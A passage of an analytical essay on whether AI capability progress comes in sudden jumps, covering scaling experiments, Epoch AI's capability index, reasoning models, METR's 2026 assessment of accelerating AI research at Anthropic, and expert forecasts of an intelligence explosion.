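Even a good forecast may give only a probability, because models trained in the same way can end up with different abilities. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random starting points for each model size. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of models that had learned to handle longer numbers and one of models that had largely failed. The share of successes rose gradually with model size.

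A gradual rise in the chance of success can look like a sudden jump to a developer who trains only one model of each size. If the chance rises from 10 to 30, 60 and 90 per cent across four sizes, the first success has a 10 per cent chance of coming at the smallest size, and chances of 27, 38 and 23 per cent of coming at the next three. The developer would see a sharp threshold whose position depended partly on luck.

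Zhao and colleagues found the same two clusters when they replaced exact scoring with a continuous measure of error. The clusters also appeared in a real language model, Qwen2.5, when they reset its last layers at random 80 times and retrained it each time on a mixture of news and exam questions. Only some copies of the 500-million-parameter model learned to answer in the exam format, while all copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model did. Training loss showed no such clusters, so a developer could not have used it to tell which copies had learned. Testing whether a frontier model gained an ability by luck would require many full-scale training runs, which no developer could easily afford.

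### Forecasts from many models at once

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected benchmark results for 77 public models from 21 families instead of training new models. Three underlying dimensions explained about 97 per cent of the variation in these results, and one of them, a kind of general capability, explained nearly 80 per cent.

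They used these dimensions to forecast performance on four of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. For the tasks that didn't involve arithmetic, they fitted curves to 47 models trained with no more computation than the smallest Llama 2 model, then tested the curves on 30 larger models. The apparent jumps became smooth S-shaped curves. The steep part of such a curve looks like a jump when there are only a few models spread over a wide range of sizes.

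The forecasts were much more accurate than ones based on training computation alone. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas before testing them on 20 later models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the forecasts remained accurate. This is good evidence that many emergent abilities are predictable, but the method needs models that already perform slightly above chance. It also assumes that new models relate to the old benchmarks as earlier ones did, which might not be true after a breakthrough in method.

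### Improvements that grow with scale

An improvement in method can also seem minor in a small experiment and become very important in a large one. Researchers measure the benefit of a new method by how many times as much computation the old method would need to match it. Suppose this factor is 1.1 at 10¹⁸ training operations and doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. At 10²⁰ operations it is 4.4, and at 10²⁶ it is about 280. A researcher who tests the method only at 10¹⁸ might dismiss the 10 per cent gain as noise. If the factor started at 0.5, the method would look harmful in the same test, but the factor would still reach 128 at 10²⁶.

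*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time, and found that the transformer's advantage grew at higher levels of performance. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating from these results gave a factor of about 77 at the computation levels of 2017 and 352 at those of 2023.

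Most other innovations in the study gave less than a twofold gain, which did not noticeably grow with scale. One exception was the rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training data. The older Kaplan rule and the newer Chinchilla rule performed similarly at small scales, but Chinchilla did better at larger ones, giving a 3.7-fold gain by 2023. In a revised version of the study, the total gain from all the innovations is about 3,360-fold, roughly half the figure Tadepalli used. The two innovations that depend on scale still account for 88 per cent of that total, measured logarithmically.

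How reassuring the transformer's history is depends on how much of the progress came from its design. Earlier estimates credited it with less than a quarter of the algorithmic gains, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that it was worth nearly two years of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 per cent of the gains they reconstructed to it. If they are right, a single insight supplied most of the progress, but its full value became clear only as developers built larger models.

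The estimate is uncertain because it is extrapolated from very small models, none with more than 29 million parameters. Small errors in the slopes would greatly change the totals. Researchers have also spent much less effort tuning LSTMs for large scales, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

Some methods applied to already trained models have also helped only above a certain scale. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to write out its reasoning beat ordinary prompting only once models were trained with about 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning to follow instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse, and helped only at around 100 billion. But other researchers soon made this fine-tuning work in smaller models of a different design, so such thresholds can change.

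A new method that works best at large scale takes time to show its full effect, because large training runs need chips, data centres and money. If computation grows fourfold a year and the benefit doubles with every tenfold increase, the benefit grows by only about 50 per cent a year. This would look like steady progress, and the transformer's growing advantage may have looked that way too.

The delay could be much shorter for a discovery made today, because the largest developers already have the hardware. Once medium-sized tests had convinced one of them that the method worked, it could use it in its next large run and gain the whole benefit at once. The factor of 280 in the example would come close to the 400-fold rise in effective compute that Greenblatt equated with two years of AI progress. The medium-sized tests would be the weaker versions that Christiano expects, but they could take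 place entirely inside one company. A developer that routinely compares methods at several sizes has a good chance of noticing the growing benefit early, while its rivals might first learn of it from the finished model.

### Single abilities and general capability

Training loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear abruptly, because the loss combines a great many skills. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) describes a simple model in which a network acquires separate skills abruptly, one after another, while its total performance improves smoothly. In a similar model by Michaud and colleagues, an ability that depends on only one skill appears abruptly. When they examined individual language tasks, most improved smoothly and a few abruptly. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), which describes their work, adds that even a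 task that depends on one skill can improve smoothly, because models learn many subtasks in parallel.

If an AI system acquired 1,000 skills at independent, random times over ten years, its general capability would rise steadily even if each skill appeared suddenly. Each skill would add only 0.1 per cent of the total, and in most years between 80 and 120 would arrive. A sudden rise in general capability would require many skills to arrive together, for instance because 300 of them depended on one missing component.

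None of these experiments found such a component. The copying circuits affected particular tasks in small models, and Ruan and colleagues found that general capability rose smoothly with the logarithm of computation within each model family. The experiments are therefore a reason to think it more likely that a particular skill, such as finding a certain kind of software flaw, will appear with little warning. They give much less reason to expect scaling alone to cause a jump in general capability. A new method whose benefit grows with scale is a more plausible cause, because it could improve many skills in the same training run.

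## What the record of frontier models shows, 2023 to 2026

A method that improved many skills in one training run would raise broad measures of frontier models' capability. Those measures now cover the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, which is widely acknowledged as a breakthrough, and a later period in which AI systems did a growing share of AI research. Either could have caused a sudden jump in the measures or changed how fast they rose.

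### The bend in the ECI

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the ECI rose by about 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of about 90 per cent. The analysis covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, but Epoch AI fitted the trend only to the 17 that set a new record. It used two connected straight lines, tried 5,000 possible dates for the point where they meet, and chose 8 April 2024 because it gave the smallest squared errors.

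A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared the two using two standard scores that penalise extra parameters. The bent line was favoured by 13.5 to 1 on one score and 5.7 to 1 on the other. Epoch AI then resampled the data at random 2,000 times, and the bent line scored better in 90 per cent of the samples on one score and about 80 per cent on the other. The 90 per cent interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, so the rate probably changed, but it is uncertain by how much.

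The interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so it ends before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The method may explain part of this mismatch. It fits lines that have to meet, so it can't show a sudden jump. If scores jump in September and then rise faster, the fitted line has to steepen before then to reach them.

The record scores themselves are less regular than the two lines. These are some of them:

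| Release | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.3 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 132.3 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.4 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.3 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 146.8 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 |

For 13 months after GPT-4, the record score barely moved. It then rose by 15 points in about eight months. At the earlier rate of 8.3 points a year estimated by Epoch AI, that rise would have taken 1.8 years, so the frontier gained a little over a year on the old trend. At the rate of the preceding 13 months, it would have taken 11 years. The slow growth in those 13 months may be partly noise, because the uncertainty interval for GPT-4's score runs from about 115 to 133.

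The 15 points came over several releases, each adding fewer than 6. None of the 17 record-setting models was two years ahead of the earlier trend, Greenblatt's threshold for a sudden jump. But 16 successive new records without such a jump are still compatible, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, with a chance of up to 17 per cent of a jump at each new record.

Equal steps on the ECI also need not represent equal increases in capability. *General capability*, an essay on how to plot AI progress, compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The statistical model determines the spacing of the points, and another reasonable spacing could straighten or sharpen the bend. It could also shrink or enlarge a jump between two consecutive AI models, but no continuous rescaling would turn the jump into a gradual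 rise.

### Reasoning models as a separate trend

In a later analysis, Epoch AI allowed for a sudden jump in capability. It fitted several kinds of curve, including a hyperbola, to four measures of progress since 2023 and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Across those three, two straight lines predicted the data best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the other models.

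This is both a jump and a change in the rate of progress, a combination that AI Impacts often found in older technologies. Epoch AI estimates that since September 2024, the frontier, led by reasoning models, has risen 14 points a year on the ECI, while models without reasoning have risen 6. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, and o3, which is, in the same week. GPT-4.1 scored 137.4 and o3 scored 146.8. At 6 points a year, models without reasoning would have needed more than a year and a half to close that gap.

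The frontier as a whole rose more smoothly because the early reasoning models were weaker than the later ones. When o1-mini came out, it was about 4 points above the previous record, and o1 and o3 added the rest over the next seven months. Christiano's argument predicts such weak early versions.

The episode was much harder to forecast than to describe afterwards. The pair of lines fits well because analysts now know which models are reasoning models, but in the summer of 2024 outsiders had no reasoning models to plot. Extending the old line from GPT-4 Turbo at 8.3 points a year would have given a score of about 133 by the end of 2024, 9 points below o1's score.

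METR's time horizon shows a similar pattern, with more noise. Using its two-line method, Epoch AI dates the acceleration in the horizon to October 2024 and puts it at 40 per cent. But the horizon of a single model can be very uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR's central estimate was 4.8 hours, with an interval from 1.8 to 20.4 hours. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, or about three and a half doublings. Three and a half doublings take 15 months at the pace METR measured from 2023 onwards, which was one every 131 days. A jump equal to a year of progress could therefore easily go unnoticed in one model's result.

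### One wave of progress or many

A faster trend does not have to last. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that reasoning added a wave of rapid progress that will level off, and that exponential growth will end unless researchers keep making breakthroughs. They reanalysed METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had found that an exponential curve fitted the data well, but Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) and found that its steepest point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

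That result depends on how the fit weights errors. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10 per cent error counts the same for an old model as for a new one. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon in minutes and squared the errors. A 10 per cent error is 16 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and half a minute for GPT-4, so squaring makes it count about 900 times as much for the newer model. The shape of their curve therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models.

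The single sigmoid is steepest around June 2025, when newly released models had horizons of roughly 100 minutes. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at its steepest point, so the curve should level off near 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the data, had a central estimate of 289 minutes. The wide interval around that estimate includes 200, so this one result doesn't refute the curve, but it does show how unreliable the curve was for predicting horizons even a week ahead.

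Their more careful model separates two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Here "base" is a model's ability without reasoning, "reasoning" is the quality of its reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Each follows its own sigmoid over time, with γ₁ and γ₂ held fixed. One ability can start to rise steeply as the other levels off, so their product can look exponential for years. The fitted turning points are November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues prove, for a simplified version with many such technologies, that growth stays roughly exponential until the last turning point and then stops.

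The sigmoid version of their two-part model had a mean squared error of 204, and the exponential version had one of 2,875. But they measured these errors on the same few AI models they had used to fit each version, and they say their aim is to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible.

One practical reason to expect some slowing is that reinforcement learning, the reward-based training behind reasoning models, began as a small part of developers' training budgets and can't keep increasing its share. Suppose its share of training computation rises from 1 to 50 per cent in two years while the total grows fourfold a year. Computation for reinforcement learning then grows 800-fold. If the total keeps growing at the same rate, it can grow at most 32-fold over the next two years, because its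 share can only double.

The ECI showed no such slowdown by September 2026. A line rising 14 points a year from o1's score in December 2024 reaches about 167 in September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model from that month, scored 167. But September 2026 is only three months after the fitted turning point for reasoning, and the ECI is a different measure from the time horizon, so the two-wave model could still be right.

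The model suggests that progress may slow, but it doesn't rule out sudden jumps. It implies that the smooth trend of the past consists of separate breakthroughs that happened to arrive one after another, and nothing in the equation prevents them from arriving together. Two waves that each multiply the horizon by ten over two years would together multiply it by a hundred, in four years if one follows the other or in two years if they coincide.

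### A benchmark that leapt

A single benchmark can rise much more abruptly than a broad index. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into small, game-like environments without explaining the rules. People can solve every environment. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

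Measured by the odds, meaning the score divided by the share still missing, most of the change came between March and July. The odds rose about 86-fold in that period and only about fourfold between July and September, although the two gains look almost equal in percentage points. A model whose odds improve steadily can seem to leap on a test because its score may rise by barely a point near the bottom of the scale and by dozens of points in the middle.

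The score depends on the test setup as well as the model. A model needs a harness, software that passes it observations, carries out its actions and manages what it can remember. The 62.7 per cent came from a standard harness that the foundation uses for all models. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The change of harness multiplied the odds by nearly 600, more than the gain from March to September on the standard harness, though odds are unreliable so close to a perfect score. The improvement from the March result to 99.9 per cent therefore came partly from the software around the model.

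Over the same months the ECI stayed close to its trend, which implies a gain of only about 6 points. Models did improve sharply, however, in the skill that ARC-AGI-3 measures. Training experiments gave reason to expect this combination. A forecaster watching only the ECI would have had no warning that models were about to become competent in unfamiliar environments, while one watching only ARC-AGI-3 would have thought that AI in general had taken off.

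### Claude Mythos as a possible step

The clearest candidate for a recent step in general capability is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in the spring of 2026. Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the ECI, the AECI. The line it fitted to eight of its leading models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6, rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, equivalent to about five months of progress at that rate.

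Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1 point above the same line, which is within the usual scatter. It was weaker than Mythos and did not advance the frontier, so it was poor evidence about where the frontier was heading. Some observers concluded from its score that Mythos was a one-time gain and that the rate of progress had not changed. Mythos's size could explain such a gain, since leaked information suggested that it belonged to a new class of models larger than the Opus class. If Anthropic had simply brought forward a larger training run, later models would fall back towards the trend as the computation used in training returned to its own trend.

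A one-time jump at the end of a series is easy to mistake for a faster rate of growth. Suppose an index has been rising by 14 points a year, and one model then adds an extra 6 points. Over the half-year that includes the jump, the index gains 13 points, a pace of 26 a year. If growth then continues at its old pace, the average since the start of that half-year falls to 20 points a year after one year and 17 after two. If the rate has really changed, the average stays near 26. Distinguishing the two requires results from later models, and in the autumn of 2026 the most informative ones were still internal to Anthropic.

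### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November 2026, reports an investigation inside the company. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and use of AI. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the analysis.

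METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. If the earlier pace was close to Anthropic's fitted trend of 13.6 points a year, the new pace would be about 26.

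From this and other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the statistical interval because it also allows for doubts about the index itself. The team disagreed about how to read the evidence, and before the investigation it had not expected a large acceleration.

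The unreleased models are the most important evidence on whether there was a sudden jump. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, in August to September, and in September to October, respectively. Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting on the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could argue that capability jumped at Mythos and the pace was otherwise unchanged, but he argues that the internal models rule this out.

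Successive estimates of the speed-up have risen, which supports him. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, in September, gave at least 1.5 times. The documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR reached 1.9 after adding newer internal models. If there had been only one jump, the estimate should have drifted down towards 1 as more models were added. A series of jumps could still produce the same rise, and three models in about four months are a small sample, but a single jump at Mythos no longer explains the data well.

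### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR, which had access to the computation figures, was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. Computation was already growing before October 2025, and steady growth helps to explain a steady rise in the index. It could explain a doubling of the pace only if it had started growing much faster. METR's conclusion also weakens the explanation that Mythos was a larger training run brought forward, at least as an account of the whole year.

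The rest is faster improvement in methods, data and the running of experiments. METR guessed that AI was responsible for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If the pace has doubled, that share means AI added 0.8 times the earlier pace, and without AI the company would be progressing at 1.2 times that pace. If the pace has risen to only 1.3 times the earlier one, AI added only 0.24. METR called the 80 per cent very uncertain and thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

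Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up their research mainly by assisting them, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. It found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. It had little confidence in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

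A doubled pace does not show that progress will keep accelerating. In the feedback equation, the growth rate doubles on the way to an explosion if returns to research are above 1, but it can also double during a temporary spurt. METR's data cover only one doubling of the growth rate, and most of the evidence that might help distinguish these cases is secret.

### Redactions and other weaknesses

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR reports that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers can see the AECI estimate and METR's conclusions but can't check most of the reasoning connecting them. METR accepts that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should.

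Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what drives the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, although it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a separate analysis from Anthropic.

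Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on Anthropic's public statements alone. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its work considerably, though less than twofold. In the private version of that document, it called it plausible that the factor exceeded 2, although it thought its central estimate, slightly below 2, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97, just under 2, from one of the indicators in the private version, but a reader of the public version could have imagined a much lower number. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

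Full publication might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Bot Mutiny reports that even the visible estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, depending on the choice of analysis.

The estimated speed-up also depends on the baseline. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own reservations, among them that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a more typical pace for those years was 16 points instead of 13.6, a current pace of 26 would be a speed-up of 1.6 times, not 1.9. The index also relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on vaguer work, such as choosing a research question. METR also saw a risk of underestimating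 progress, since automating more research tasks could speed it up further.

The most dramatic figures are the least reliable. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as without AI, twice the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. In May 2026, METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and pointed to its own research on how badly people judge such gains. The twelvefold gain that staff reported in personal productivity accompanied only a roughly twofold gain in the pace of progress.

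### Why the public trend stayed straight

Two months before METR's report, the technologist Ramez Naam asked in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) why so little of the predicted acceleration had appeared. One of his examples was OpenAI's tests on real research tasks, whose results he read as flat. METR's findings do not refute that example, because they concern another company and measure well-specified tasks. Models could improve quickly on such tasks while making little progress on the open-ended parts of research.

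The ECI record rose by 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), close to its usual pace. Anthropic's index rose much faster over roughly the same period. Both measurements can be correct, which weakens any argument that progress inside the companies is steady because the public trend is straight.

Part of the difference is Anthropic catching up. In October 2025, its best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 146.4 on Epoch AI's index, about 4 points below the record. A gain of 26 points would take the company to about 172 a year later, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra. That is a lead of roughly four months at the index's usual pace, but it does not appear in the public record because the model is unreleased. The calculation is rough because the two indices use different benchmarks and their points may not be equal.

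When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison with them less informative. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind has sped up internally, because no evaluator has published a comparable investigation of either company.

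An industry's revenue can also start growing faster without any company's growth rate rising. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in the part of 2026 he covers. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Combined growth sped up because Anthropic's share of the total rose. It will stay at the higher rate only if Anthropic can sustain its pace as the larger company.

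Naam's scepticism about an intelligence explosion is compatible with a doubling in the pace of progress. A doubling lets a company make two years of progress in one, whereas an explosion would compress years of progress into months or less. But the doubling would have been hard to see in the public record while it happened. The released models suggested a one-time jump in the spring followed by a return to trend. The strongest evidence against that reading came from models that finished training between July and October, which outsiders didn't learn about until November.

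## What experts and forecasters expect

Trends and equations leave a lot to judgement, especially when the most informative data are private. Surveys and forecasts show how people who know the field use that judgement. They help show how low a probability of a jump an informed person can defend, but they are not separate evidence for or against one, because their probabilities rest largely on the same trends and equations.

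### AI researchers' answers in 2023

In autumn 2023, AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers, 15 per cent of those contacted. Most questions went to only a random subset of the sample.

About 300 respondents considered the argument for an intelligence explosion, assuming that unaided machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median respondent gave this about an even chance (41 to 60 per cent) of being broadly correct. Because the argument is only that feedback "could" have this effect, respondents could accept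 it without predicting that it will.

Other questions asked how likely certain outcomes were at fixed times after such machines arrive. The median answers hardly changed over three surveys:

| Outcome | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive technological progress after 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress after 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans after 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
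| AI vastly better than humans after 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The median respondent did not expect a rapid leap past human ability, and put the chance of one within two years at 10 per cent. At least half of the respondents put it at 10 per cent or more.

In 2022, survey respondents gave human-level machines a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2060. By the 2023 survey that date had moved to 2047, but expectations of what would follow stayed the same. Respondents probably based those expectations more on general arguments than on recent models. Both surveys also came before reasoning models and before AI began to write most of the code at leading companies.

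The wording of a question can greatly change the answers. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating all tasks, respondents gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047, but when the question was about all occupations, the date was 2116. Respondents who estimated the probability of human-level machines by given years put them 34 years away, while those who estimated the year for given probabilities put them 17 years away. Different wording could easily have changed the 10 per cent figure too.

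### The international safety reports

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which governments commissioned from a large group of experts, said that sudden, broad improvements in algorithms are "rare but cannot be ruled out". It described the evidence that they are rare as highly limited. That evidence came from statistical models of short benchmark records.

According to the 2026 edition, AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at about the current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

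### The paper by 22 authors

On 28 September 2026, GovAI released *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They argue that automated research could compress years of AI progress into months or less. They think AI will automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it.

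Chan and colleagues first estimate the size of the AI workforce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and AI models produce about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. That gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if they allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The calculation assumes that AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's models. The result depends heavily on that assumption. In Eth and Davidson's cautious case, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts.

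They estimate the acceleration using the feedback equation, with exponents averaged from three fields of AI research (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01). With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, after which progress runs more than ten times as fast as today.

The λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. Economists usually assume a value below 1, and 1.40 would mean that doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged but lengthens the 17 months to about 32, which is still very fast. However, the 90 per cent intervals for r extend below 1 in two of the three fields, and progress would slow down if r were below 1.

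Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, mixed and partly indirect:

- They consider it unclear whether useful experiments need more computing power as frontier models grow, which could prevent a software-driven explosion.
- They have no data on which research tasks will resist automation, and no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow the loop.
- Past estimates of r may be too high, because computing power was growing at the same time and some algorithms help only at large scale.
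- The supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. Models can generate their own training data in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the results, but biology may require slow experiments.

They also judged that AI had not yet raised research productivity enough to trigger an explosion, though newer systems were probably approaching that point. Olson (2026) reported in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that they regard an explosion as far from certain. Several of them work for the companies concerned, so they have access to private evidence but also a stake in how the public sees it. The paper makes a good case that an explosion is consistent with what researchers know, but it doesn't give a probability.

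### Forecasts revised in November 2026

METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before led several forecasters to change their estimates within days. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved his median date for an AI that could take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. All the group's forecasters now expected this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. METR's report was the largest single influence on these estimates.

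Christiano's revision is notable because he had long argued for gradual progress. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he saw a 15 per cent chance of very powerful AI by 2030 and a 40 per cent chance by 2040. Patel called these timelines relatively modest in *Paul Christiano*. In November 2026 Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if development did not slow, according to Patel's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. The change is large, though the two milestones may not be identical.

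Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he also raised his probability of sustained acceleration from 50 per cent to about two thirds in two months. This is a fairly small update, which implies that he considered the new evidence about twice as likely if acceleration would last as if it would not. Part of that evidence was AI systems' progress on a set of freelance projects that take people about ten hours each. The systems had completed under 2 per cent of the projects acceptably a year earlier, and now completed about 40 per cent.

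Christiano gave a series of public lectures in Toronto that month, using mathematics as one of his main examples. He claimed that AI had brought more progress in the field during October than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he qualified the comparison by saying that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power. In the transcript *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026), Christiano says that no quantitative model or reference class can supply the probability of an AI takeover, so any figure is a subjective opinion. His forecasts of rapid progress don't require a sudden jump, because a feedback loop could produce the same result through many small steps.

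### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, took no part in the Anthropic study and saw only the public version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from the doubled pace of progress and works out how much faster researchers must have become.

Effective compute grows through more training computation and better algorithms. If each used to supply half of the growth and computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

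She also assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, as in the formula √(L·E), so a two- to threefold gain in research output requires a four- to ninefold gain in labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She guesses that this gain is now about tenfold. That is close to the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's informal staff polls, but both figures are very uncertain.

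The calculation may explain how staff could feel ten times as productive while the company progressed only twice as fast. But the result depends heavily on the formula. If labour were a poorer substitute for experiments, researchers would need a much larger productivity gain for the same speedup, and perhaps no gain would be enough.

Cotra concludes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This holds only if acceleration compounds, meaning that better AI keeps speeding up research by more than the growing difficulty slows it down. Suppose, for illustration, that progress now runs at twice its old pace. If it stays there, the next 21 months will bring as much progress as three and a half years at the old pace. If the pace doubles again after every two years' worth of progress, the same 21 months will bring six years' worth, and the six weeks after that will bring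 another two. The two paths are identical for the first 12 months. METR observed one doubling, which isn't enough to tell whether another will follow.

### Sceptics and longer timelines

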